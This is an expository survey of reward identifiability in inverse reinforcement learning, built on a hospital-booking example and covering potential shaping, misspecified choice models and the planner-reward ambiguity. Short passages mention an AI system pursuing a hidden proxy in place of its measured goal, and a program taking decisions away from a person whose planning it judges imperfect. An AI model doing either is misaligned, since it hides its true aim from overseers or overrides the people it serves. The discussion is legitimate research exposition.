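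The hospital has no such known reward. Suppose that in the weeks with a Tuesday session, the patient expected Wednesday's ten minutes to overrun to forty, perhaps because that had happened once. Tuesday's thirty minutes would then have seemed ten minutes shorter than Wednesday's session, just as Thursday's ten were ten minutes shorter than Wednesday's twenty. The logit model predicts odds of 9 to 1 in both kinds of week for someone whose reward falls by 0.22 with every minute of pain, Tuesdays included.

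## Which other reward functions fit the same choices?

Suppose the hospital knew that the logit choice model was correct for its patient and that her beliefs about every session were accurate, and had recorded enough of her bookings to know exactly how often she picks each option. More than one reward function would still predict those frequencies, and these functions could differ on whether she minds pain on Tuesdays.

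A reward function is identifiable if, under the stated assumptions, the data determine it up to differences that do not matter for the purpose. A program that only has to book the sessions she would book can ignore many differences that are crucial for judging whether her preferences are reasonable.

### Scale and constants

Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the same policy remains best. A logit model estimates rewards only relative to the noise in the patient's choices, so the hospital can infer the scale of her rewards from her bookings only if it already knows how noisy those choices are.

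Adding the same amount to every reward is harmless only if every plan includes that amount equally often. In the three-state model of the patient's decision, Tuesday's hour takes one move and Wednesday's ten minutes take two, with returns of −60 and −9 if each minute of pain has a reward of −1. Subtracting 60 from the reward for each move lowers Tuesday's return to −120 and Wednesday's to −60 + 0.9 × (−70), or −123, which makes Tuesday the better choice. The subtraction penalizes her for remaining untreated. It would make no difference if it also applied at every step after treatment, because both returns would then fall by 600.

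### Potential shaping

There is a much larger family of changes that never affect which policy is optimal. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and set it to zero for states where nothing further happens. Then add to the reward for each move from s to s′ the discounted potential of the new state, minus the potential of the old one:

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the additions sum to

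[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, the γ²Φ(s₂) in the second cancels against the third, and so on, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The total reward of every plan that starts in s₀ therefore changes by the same amount, so the plans' ranking stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this transformation, known as potential shaping, in 1999 and proved that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

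Take a patient who is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays and set her potential to 60 in the state "untreated on Monday" and 0 in the other two states:

| | Original reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Taking Tuesday's hour | 0 | −60 |
| Booking Wednesday | 0 | −60 |
| Wednesday's ten minutes | −10 | −10 |
| Return from Tuesday | 0 | −60 |
| Return from Wednesday | −9 | −69 |

Tuesday is better by 9 under both functions, so we can't tell them apart from these bookings, however many we observe, whether she always chooses the best option or follows the logit model. But the second function describes a patient who minds every minute of pain equally and finds arranging a Wednesday as bad as an hour of pain, perhaps because her sister can't drive her that day. Only the first patient has a preference that anyone would call unreasonable.

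This problem did not arise in the hospital's earlier fit because its two features counted only minutes of pain and could not represent the trouble of arranging a Wednesday. The fit had a unique answer partly because the designers had already excluded a sensible alternative.

### A second environment

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that is compatible with an entropy-regularised policy, the kind that the soft Bellman equations produce. Under those equations, τ log π(a|s) equals Q(s,a) − V(s). Writing out Q and solving for the reward gives

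r(s,a) = τ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ × the average of V over the next states

The choices determine the first term. Cao and colleagues proved that V can be any function of the state, and that each V gives exactly one reward function consistent with the observed policy. With n states and k actions, the reward function has nk unknown values. The choice probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they provide only n(k − 1) independent numbers. This leaves one free number per state, which is the value of V there. Changing V is potential shaping again, with Φ equal to minus the change in V.

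The ambiguity arises because the value of an action combines its immediate reward with the value of what follows, and choices reveal only the combination. Changing what follows can separate the two. If the same reward function also governs choices in a second environment, or at a second discount rate, it must satisfy a second equation of this form. Setting the two expressions for the reward equal gives nk equations with 2n unknowns. Cao and colleagues call a pair of environments value-distinguishing if these equations determine the unknowns up to a constant, in which case the reward is also identified up to a constant.

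For example, suppose the booking page begins to lose half of all Wednesday bookings, so that the patient has to choose again one step later. A patient who dreads arranging Wednesdays might then have to do it several times. The table compares the two earlier reward functions with a third, which assigns −60 to Tuesday's hour, −6 to booking Wednesday and −70 to Wednesday's ten minutes:

| How much better Tuesday is | Indifferent to Tuesday's pain | Dreads arranging Wednesdays | Minds Wednesday's pain most |
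|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weeks, γ = 0.9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Half of Wednesday bookings lost, γ = 0.9 | 4.5 | 31.5 | 4.5 |
| Ordinary weeks, γ = 0.5 | 5 | 5 | −19 |

The lost bookings distinguish the patient who dreads arranging Wednesdays from the other two. They can't distinguish a patient who is indifferent to Tuesday's pain from one with the third reward function, who minds pain on both days but minds each minute on Wednesday seven times as much. To tell those two apart, the hospital would have to observe her when she discounts the future more heavily, because under the third function she would then book Wednesday. A change in discounting would not be enough alone, because the first two functions predict the same bookings at any γ. With all three sets of bookings and a known noise level, only one reward function remains.

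*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if shaping the reward with one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same new function. Nearly identical environments also make the inferred reward unreliable in practice, because small errors in the measured frequencies become large errors in the reward. Researchers can also rarely get people to change their discount rates. Cao and colleagues' theorem compares two agents with the same rewards, which is a strong assumption to make about two patients.

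A deadline can sometimes make a second environment unnecessary. The last choice before it reflects only the immediate reward and the known value of the state the person ends up in, while earlier choices also reflect rewards further in the future. Cao and colleagues prove that choices in one environment with a deadline can identify a reward up to a constant, provided that the reward doesn't change over time, every state is reachable in the same number of steps, and the time spent in each state varies enough between plans.

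### What each kind of data leaves open

Bookings are only one source of evidence. The hospital could also ask the patient to compare whole courses of treatment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, classified what different kinds of data leave undetermined when there is an unlimited amount of them:

| Kind of data | What it leaves open |
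|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly the same actions optimal |
| Logit choices of actions | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible results of an action |
| Logit comparisons of complete histories | Potential shaping with equal potential in all starting states; steps that never occur |
| Logit comparisons of fragments of any length | Only steps that cannot occur |
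| Error-free rankings of complete histories | At least as much as logit comparisons of them, plus scale |
| Preferences between lotteries over histories | The same as logit comparisons of complete histories, plus scale |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. A person who always picks the better option reveals only which one it is, but if she follows the logit model, her error rate also shows how much better it is. If she can compare a single step with no step at all, the reward for that step is the log odds that she chooses it, multiplied by the noise level. This requires knowing the exact form of the noise and asking each question many times.

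Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the reward function will be used. Skalse and colleagues call a use tolerant of an ambiguity if all the functions that fit the data lead to the same result. Finding the best policy in the same environment is tolerant of most of the ambiguities in the table. The main exception is the ambiguity left by an error-free ranking. If the patient ranks no pain above ten minutes of pain, and ten minutes above an hour, that ranking doesn't determine whether the program should give her ten minutes for certain or a one-in-ten chance of an hour.

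Combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out reward functions that the other allows. But Skalse and colleagues found that most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so observing a person in several environments may be more useful than collecting several kinds of data about one.

### Moving to another hospital

The second row of the table includes a change that can be harmful, although it looks harmless. Suppose Wednesday's session is equally likely to be with an experienced nurse or a trainee, and the patient's reward is −10 in either case. Another function gives her +90 with the experienced nurse and −110 with the trainee. The average is still −10, so both functions predict the same bookings.

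If she moves to a hospital where the experienced nurse handles 60% of the sessions, her true reward is still −10 on average. The other function now gives 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 110, or +10, so a program that had learned it would treat ten minutes of pain as something she enjoys. By raising one of the two rewards and lowering the other by the same amount, we could make this prediction any number without changing the fit in the first hospital.

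Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds generally. If the probabilities of an action's results differ at all in the new environment, the action's predicted average reward there can be any number, depending on which of the reward functions that fit the old data is used. Collecting more logit choices in the old environment doesn't help.

The theorem assumes that rewards can depend on what an action leads to. If they depend only on the state and the action, this ambiguity disappears, but the designers would then have to assume that the patient does not care which nurse she gets.

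Knowing someone's reward function may not be enough to predict what they will do in a new setting, because behaviour also depends on beliefs about cause and effect. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease. The system correctly predicts the results of both in the patients it has seen, and the observer knows that it aims to maximise recovery. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and the new patients take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level.

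Two causal models make the same predictions for the old patients. Under one model, the first treatment would help 20% of the new patients and the second would help 80%. Under the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who doesn't know which model the system uses can't tell which treatment it will choose. The old data narrow the possible range of the second treatment's expected advantage from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. This range includes zero, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

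Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when an observer can rule out a decision under this kind of change. The observer is more likely to be able to do so if the new condition, here the fixed level of blood pressure, was already common among the old patients. Watching the system in several environments also narrows the range. If the observer knows only that some part of the environment will change in an unspecified way, they can rule out nothing from the old behaviour.

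These limits apply even when the observer can measure what the system is trying to maximise. If the system pursues a hidden proxy, the range depends on how closely the proxy tracks the measured goal. For example, if the proxy counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients that the measured outcome counts as healthy, the lower limit on the second treatment's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If there is no known connection between the two, the limit falls to −1, the lowest possible value.

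### When the choice model is wrong

So far we have assumed that the hospital knows how the patient chooses. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model will fully capture how people's behaviour depends on what they want. They derive exact conditions for how far a person's policy can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes unreliable.

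A mistake about the overall noise level affects only the scale of the inferred rewards, but a mistake about discounting is worse because it can change their relative sizes. Suppose a patient minds every minute of pain equally and has a daily discount factor γ of 0.5. She prefers ten minutes of pain tomorrow to six today, because tomorrow's ten count as only five now. An observer who assumes a γ of 0.9 counts them as nine, and so wrongly concludes that a minute of pain today is at least 1.5 times as bad for her as a minute tomorrow, even before discounting.

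Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. They also cite Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that being wrong about which options a person had can be catastrophic. The hospital would make this mistake if its records listed a Wednesday session that the booking page never showed.

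Most methods assume exponential discounting, in which a reward t steps away gets a weight of γᵗ. Behavioural scientists have often found that hyperbolic discounting, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), describes people better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gym membership to show how hyperbolic discounting can make a person reverse her plans. Buying the membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step −16, and enjoying the benefits after that +30. With k at 1, the plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so she buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so she goes home. Only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals.

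A second reward function gives +1 for buying the membership, −1 for exercising and 0 for the benefits. If she plans afresh at each step without foreseeing her change of mind, both functions make buying better than going home by 1, and exercising worse than going home by 1. She would therefore behave identically under either, even with logit noise. It's not obvious which policy is best for her, since her preferences at the start and at the gym conflict. But if we side with her preferences at the start, a friend carrying out her original plan should make her exercise under the first function and let her go home under the second.

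Skalse and Abate prove that when people discount non-exponentially, their behaviour usually isn't enough to identify the optimal policy. This is worse than the ambiguity in the exponential case, where potential shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

Comparisons have a similar weakness. The standard model assumes people compare two clips by adding up the rewards within each. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead respond to regret, or how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best available decisions. Their model predicted people's comparisons better than the standard one and led to reward functions that produced better behaviour.

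Suppose one clip shows a patient sitting through ten painful minutes of treatment, and another shows her cancelling. The benefits of the treatment come after the clips end. A sensible judge picks the first clip because cancelling was a mistake. A program that adds up only the rewards within the clips would infer, absurdly, that the judge prefers ten minutes of pain to none.

### People who fall short of the best choice

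An observer can assume a limit on how much reward people lose through their mistakes, without specifying how they make them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) keep every reward function under which a demonstrator's return is within some amount ε of the best possible return. They call these functions the feasible reward set. With several demonstrators, each with their own ε, they keep only the functions that meet this condition for every demonstrator.

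To apply this to the patient's choice of Tuesday's hour over Wednesday's ten minutes, let t and d be her costs per minute on Tuesdays and other days, and require them to be non-negative and add up to 1. The feasible functions satisfy

60t − 9d ≤ ε

If ε is 0, t can be at most 0.13. If ε is 25.5, t and d can both be 0.5, which means that she minds every minute equally and made a large mistake. So whether her choice is evidence of a strange preference depends on how large a mistake the designers are willing to attribute to her.

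Adding a demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set or leave it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set must shrink if the new demonstrator spends enough time, relative to the size of their permitted mistakes, on states and actions that nobody else has tried. None of the demonstrators has to be close to optimal, as long as together they rule out the wrong reward functions.

Kim and colleagues tested this in a grid world with twenty portals, using demonstrators who each knew how to use only one. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible return under the inferred reward, so a good fit scores near zero. Increasing the number of demonstrators from one to twenty reduced the shortfall from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy fit, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators often do, including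 their shared mistakes.

They found the same pattern with a language model that learned to solve arithmetic problems using five tools. It learned from demonstrators who had each mastered one tool. With all five demonstrators, the fitted model scored the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time. The maximum-entropy model averaged 32% across the different numbers of demonstrators, worse than the 50% that a constant reward would get.

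The feasible set still contains the constant reward, so Kim and colleagues pick the function in the set that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy known to be bad. The method also requires someone to supply the ε values. If ε is too small, the set may exclude the true reward function, and adding demonstrators will never restore it.

### What more data can settle

With a hundred times as many bookings from the same two kinds of week, the hospital could estimate the patient's Tuesday weight about ten times as precisely. It still could not tell whether she is indifferent to Tuesday's pain or finds a Wednesday troublesome to arrange, because both explanations predict exactly the same frequencies. Lost bookings could separate those two explanations, and sessions of other lengths would show whether how bad the pain is for her grows in proportion to time or more slowly. To find out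 whether she cares which nurse she gets, the hospital would have to change how often each nurse is on duty.

However much the hospital varies her weeks, more than one reward function will still fit her bookings. We can't infer from them a constant added to every plan's total reward, or her reward in a state she can never reach. The constant is harmless for almost any purpose, but her reward in the unreachable state will matter if she moves somewhere she can reach it.

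More data also may not correct a wrong choice model. Even with unlimited bookings, the program may converge on a reward function that isn't hers. New kinds of weeks might reveal the error if no single reward function fits them all, but the hospital would still have to choose a replacement model. Learning that model from the same bookings would add another ambiguity, between what she wants and how she errs.

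## Can a person's mistakes be told apart from what the person wants?

Suppose the hospital knows nothing about how its patient chooses a session based on what she wants. She may compare the sessions carefully, click on whichever slot the page shows first, or confuse the days. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" for whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including mistakes and biases. Perfect maximisation is one planner and logit choice is another. Most of the fits described so far assume a planner and infer only the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer can learn when both are unknown.

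A planner p takes in a reward function R and produces a policy. A pair (p, R) is compatible with someone's behaviour when p(R) = π, where π is that person's policy. To set aside ordinary shortages of data, the observer is assumed to know already what the person would do in every state.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Whether the patient loves pain, hates it or cares only about the colour of the waiting room, some planner produces exactly the bookings she makes.

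With potential shaping, watching the patient in a second environment could narrow down the reward function. That does not work here, because a planner that ignores rewards can match her behaviour in the second environment too. Bayesian methods run into the same problem. They need the probability of her behaviour under each reward function, which is an average over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p

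This can't be calculated without P(p), the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions.

### Five accounts of one booking

Take the patient's choice of Tuesday's hour over Wednesday's ten minutes, and let rewards range from −1 to 1. At least five accounts fit it:

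| Planner | Reward for Tuesday's hour | Reward for Wednesday's ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Books Tuesday whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| Keeps the default, Tuesday, unless Wednesday is better by at least 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Keeps the default, Tuesday, unless Wednesday is worse by at least 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

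Armstrong and Mindermann call the accounts in the top three rows degenerate. In these accounts, the patient wants nothing, wants exactly what she does, or always does what she least wants. Anyone can build such accounts for any policy, however complicated. For example, a reward of 1 for whatever she would do in each state and 0 for everything else makes her a perfect maximiser.

The fourth row gives the explanation a sensible nurse might offer, that the patient dislikes pain, at 0.01 per minute, but rarely changes a default. The last row reverses both the reward function and the planner. In general, the negated planner −p produces from a reward function R the policy that p would produce from −R. Applying −p to −R therefore gives p(R), the same policy as before.

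Offering the patient new sessions can't distinguish the nurse's account from its reverse, because both predict the same choices. If Tuesday's session grew to ninety minutes, Wednesday would be better by 0.8 on the nurse's account, enough for the patient to abandon the default. On the reversed account, Wednesday would be worse by 0.8, and she would switch because it was worse. But a program that accepts the nurse's account should help her by moving her to Wednesday, whereas one that accepts the reverse should look for the longest session available.

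### What a wrong guess can cost

Regret measures the cost of acting on the wrong reward function. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the best return available under R minus the return that π brings:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann take over a theorem that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for systems that observe a corrupted reward. Whatever policy an assistant follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible:

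max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

With two sessions, the largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the program books a session worth −1 and the other was worth 1. If the program books Tuesday with probability q, its expected regret is 2q when Tuesday is the session worth −1 and 2(1 − q) when Wednesday is. The larger of these is never below 1, and it equals 1 only when q is one half. So without assumptions about the patient's planner, no program can have a lower worst-case expected regret than one that ignores her bookings and tosses a coin.

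The bound applies to the worst reward function. A program's expected performance can be much better if there is good reason to think that function unlikely, but that reason can't come from her behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann also use regret to describe manipulation. Suppose the booking page hides Wednesday's sessions behind three menus, and the patient then books Tuesday. One account is that she is rational and wants Tuesdays whenever the menus are there. Another is that her preferences haven't changed, and her planner fails when a page is confusing. Both accounts fit her choice, but hiding the sessions causes her regret, and so counts as overriding her preferences, only on the second. They point out that this definition has an uncomfortable side, since a program that knows someone's reward function and finds her planner imperfect can increase her return by taking her decisions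 away from her.

### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that assuming simpler hypotheses are more probable does not solve this problem. That assumption is usually enough to get around results like the first theorem, which machine-learning researchers call no-free-lunch theorems. Scientists rely on a similar preference for simplicity when they choose among the infinitely many curves that pass through any set of data points.

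They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The argument has three steps:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can compute the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes only a short extra program, so no compatible pair is much simpler than the policy.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build a degenerate pair with another short program. To get the patient who wants nothing, for example, add a reward of zero everywhere and an instruction to ignore it.
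3. Start from the simplest compatible pair, whatever it is. Going through the policy to a degenerate pair adds at most some small number of bits, c. The degenerate pairs are therefore within c bits of the minimum.

Negating both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few bits, so the reversed account of the patient is about as simple as the nurse's, and a preference for simplicity can't even establish whether she likes pain.

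The size of c depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair needs a very long program. The proof therefore assumes a reasonable language, meaning one in which the conversions are short. What makes a language reasonable in general is an open problem, but the conversions consist of applying a function, searching for a maximum and changing a sign, which take a line or two in ordinary programming languages.

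Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. If we also count a program's running time, the pair with zero reward is still about as complex as the policy itself. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours a reward of zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours a simple maximiser. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex excludes all three degenerate pairs. However, a pair that combines two of them, using one in some states and the other in the rest, could meet this requirement, and Armstrong and Mindermann see no reason to expect the pair we want to be any simpler than this mixture.

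### What remains a conjecture

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity, given a reasonable language. They only conjecture that the pair people would endorse, the one that matches our judgements about what is a mistake, is not close to that minimum. They can't state this conjecture precisely, because a formal definition of the endorsed pair would probably solve the problem.

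Armstrong and Mindermann offer three kinds of evidence. The first is that biases are intricate. In a study by Ariely and colleagues, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. An account of someone's mistakes has to include such details. But Armstrong and Mindermann recognise that the policy already contains most of them, so the important question is how much information the endorsed pair adds to the policy.

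Their second kind of evidence is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, so someone who knows only a person's policy must still choose which behaviour to treat as mistaken. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky presented people with the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence axiom. The participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The third kind of evidence is that people have looked for a theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple one.

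All of this is hard to express as a number of bits. Disagreement shows that more than one account is defensible, but a short description might be enough to pick one out. A long failure to find a simple theory is weak evidence that none exists, as Armstrong and Mindermann more or less concede.

Under the usual simplicity prior, the observer has no good reason to choose the endorsed pair, whether or not the conjecture is true. Each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so if the endorsed pair is a hundred bits longer than the degenerate ones, the observer will practically rule it out. If the conjecture is false and the endorsed pair is also near the minimum length, it is about as probable as the degenerate pairs and its own negation.

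### The assumptions people share

People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. If a man walks into a glass door, nobody infers that he wanted to hit his nose. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so these observers must be relying on something other than behaviour and simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for these extra beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational. One candidate is charity, which favours interpretations that make a person seem more reasonable.

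We would still need such assumptions even if we could look inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of cards, but he is betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to hold those cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he does hold them. The two reward functions are opposites. If we could read the algorithm she follows, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she expects to win or to lose. But we would have to know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that chance, and the variables in a human brain are not labelled.

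Researchers can also build the assumptions into a model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) modeled people who choose with logit noise but may also have false beliefs or discount hyperbolically, as in the earlier example of the abandoned gym visit. Their simulated people walk through a small grid of streets to find lunch. A "naive" person does not foresee temptation, so she takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a donut store and goes in. A "sophisticated" person with the same tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the store.

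Evans and colleagues described each possible person by a set of utilities, beliefs about which restaurants were open, a type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting), a discount rate and a noise level. They assigned uniform priors within fixed ranges and computed the posterior. In one test, the person ate at the donut store twice and at the cafe once, reaching the cafe by the long route. The posterior probability that she preferred the cafe was 0.59. Without hyperbolic discounting in the model, the inference was that she preferred donuts and that her trip to the cafe was noise.

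They then asked 50 people about the same three trips, and 27 of them (54%) inferred a preference for the cafe, which is too close to an even split to establish much. Two other experiments were more informative. In one, 120 people who had already seen evidence that the walker liked the cafe rated explanations of the walks, and they gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the other, 71 different people wrote their own explanations without that evidence, and the three most common kinds were the three to which the model assigned the highest probability. To explain the long route to the cafe, for example, some supposed that the walker was heading for a noodle shop and found it closed.

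Evans and colleagues' model could separate temptation from desire because they had excluded every planner except noisy maximisers with false beliefs or hyperbolic discounting. This ruled out, for example, a person who tries to minimise reward. They also judged the model by its agreement with people, so its success shows that it shares some of our normative assumptions. They describe finding another standard as a priority for further work.

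### Learning the bias or specifying it

Psychologists have described too many biases for anyone to model each one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They used a differentiable planner, a planning procedure whose settings can be adjusted gradually to fit what people do. This sometimes led to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. But a differentiable planner only approximates exact planning, and the approximation worsened the inferences far more than learning the bias improved them. They concluded that for the foreseeable future, systems will need to combine learning from data with what we know about human biases.

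Learning the planner also doesn't avoid the theorem, because some assumption still has to exclude the degenerate planners. Armstrong and Mindermann mention two that researchers have used. One is that the planner is close to noisily rational. The other is that the reward function is already known in some examples, so the planner can be learned from those first.

A person's bias can help an observer infer what the person wants, if the observer knows what the bias is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that, in three simulated environments, some biased people reveal more about their rewards than rational people do, if the observer models the bias correctly. In one case, a person stands near a dangerous hole, with a small reward in one direction and a larger one in the other. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so her behaviour doesn't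 show which is larger. An optimist underestimates the danger and heads straight for the larger reward. But an observer who assumed the optimist was rational might conclude that she didn't mind falling in.

Inattention is another source of mistakes. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) modelled drivers who plan as if the road contained only the objects they attend to. A driver weighs the usefulness of noticing an object against the effort, but may also have a habit of ignoring, say, ice. The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits in a simple grid world and tried to infer each driver's habits from 125 drives. They recovered the habits concerning ice and traffic cones well, but those concerning parked cars much less accurately. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that even a driver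 inclined to overlook parked cars will usually pay attention to them, so the habit has little effect on her behaviour.

They also fitted standard inverse reinforcement learning to 100 drives by a simulated driver who tends to ignore ice. This method assumes that the driver sees everything, so it attributes driving over ice to a reward for doing so. Even when they supplied the rest of the true reward function, the fitted driver was more erratic than the original and sometimes never reached the goal. It also largely avoided the second of two icy patches that the original driver used about equally often.

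A wrong planner can be detected here only because the reward function had few adjustable parameters. If every action in every state had its own reward, a logit planner could reproduce how often the driver took each action anywhere on the grid, and the mistake would be absorbed into the inferred rewards.

Finally, Banerjee and colleagues simulated 215 drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo, and recovered their habits from about twelve minutes of driving each. In all these tests they knew the drivers' rewards and inferred only the biases. They have not yet tried the method on human drivers, or inferred rewards and biases together.

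Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, did use human data, from 52 people who guided a simulated pedestrian across a road and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. Standard methods assume that people look arbitrarily far ahead. The new model combines several planners, each of which adds up rewards over a different number of steps and estimates the value of whatever comes later. The mixture depends on the situation, so a person can look further ahead on an empty road than in front of a truck. The table gives the share of actions predicted correctly in episodes that the researchers had held back from the fit:

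| Method | Pedestrian crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Mixture of planners fixed for each episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of planners that varies by situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Predicting actions directly, with no reward function | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The new model inferred rewards similar to those from the standard method, with average correlations of about 0.75 for the crossing and 0.86 for the highway. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from a better account of how people plan. We can't use predictive accuracy to judge whether the rewards are right, since the most accurate method in the table doesn't use rewards.

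Evidence from outside the task would help more. On the highway, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about impulsive action changed their foresight more when they were near another car, with a correlation of 0.42 after adjusting for how well they did. The result for the crossing was weaker and could easily be due to chance. The approach assumes that a person's reward function stays the same however far ahead she looks. If danger also changes what she cares about, the model will attribute at least some of that change to her foresight.

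### People who are still learning what they like

Some apparent mistakes are experiments. A patient who has never had a Wednesday session may book one to find out what it is like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who watches films of many genres before discovering that she likes thrillers. They ask what an observer can infer from her choices without seeing how much she enjoys each film.

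The answer depends on how the person learns. The first assumption is only that she is a "no-regret" learner, which means that her average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero over time. An observer can then do nearly as well as she does by always predicting that her latest choice is the best one, but he can't in general learn anything else about her preferences. Suppose she picks a thriller every evening. She would be a no-regret learner if thrillers were worth 1 to her and all other films 0, and also if every genre were worth the same. Since her choices are identical in both cases, any method of inferring her preferences from them will be far wrong in at least one case.

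Abdel Sadek and colleagues then assume she follows the logit model, using estimates of her own rewards that become more accurate over time. As with the noisy comparisons earlier, how often she picks each genre now reveals how much she likes it. If her total error after T choices grows in proportion to the square root of T, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so his average error shrinks towards zero. This holds only if she tries every option, her estimates converge on her true rewards, and the observer knows her noise level. They acknowledge that the logit model does not realistically describe people's limited rationality.

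At the hospital, the patient's early bookings may therefore be poor evidence of what she wants, and her later ones may show only her favourite day. If she eventually books Tuesday every week, the program can safely offer her Tuesdays, but it will have little evidence of how bad Wednesday would be for her if the Tuesday clinic closed.

### Reasons missing from the record

A choice can also look like a mistake because the observer knows less than the person choosing. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records leave out blood pressure, a standard fit will imply that B is the better treatment and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. An equally good explanation is that every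 patient received the right treatment. Which explanation we believe depends on whether we trust the records or the doctors more.

Benac and colleagues assume the doctors chose well, and ask how much information must be missing from the records for their choices to be close to optimal. They first fit a single reward function to the records and hold it fixed. Then they look for the smallest adjustments to the rewards, made separately for each patient's case, that make the recorded actions appear nearly optimal. They use the total size of these adjustments to measure how much the records may leave out.

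They tested the measure by hiding information. In a navigation task where one hidden fact determined which way the traveller turned, the average adjustment was 1.2. It was 1.1 when one hidden fact determined two turns, and 2.7 when each turn depended on a separate hidden fact. The measure therefore responded to the amount of hidden information, not the number of puzzling choices.

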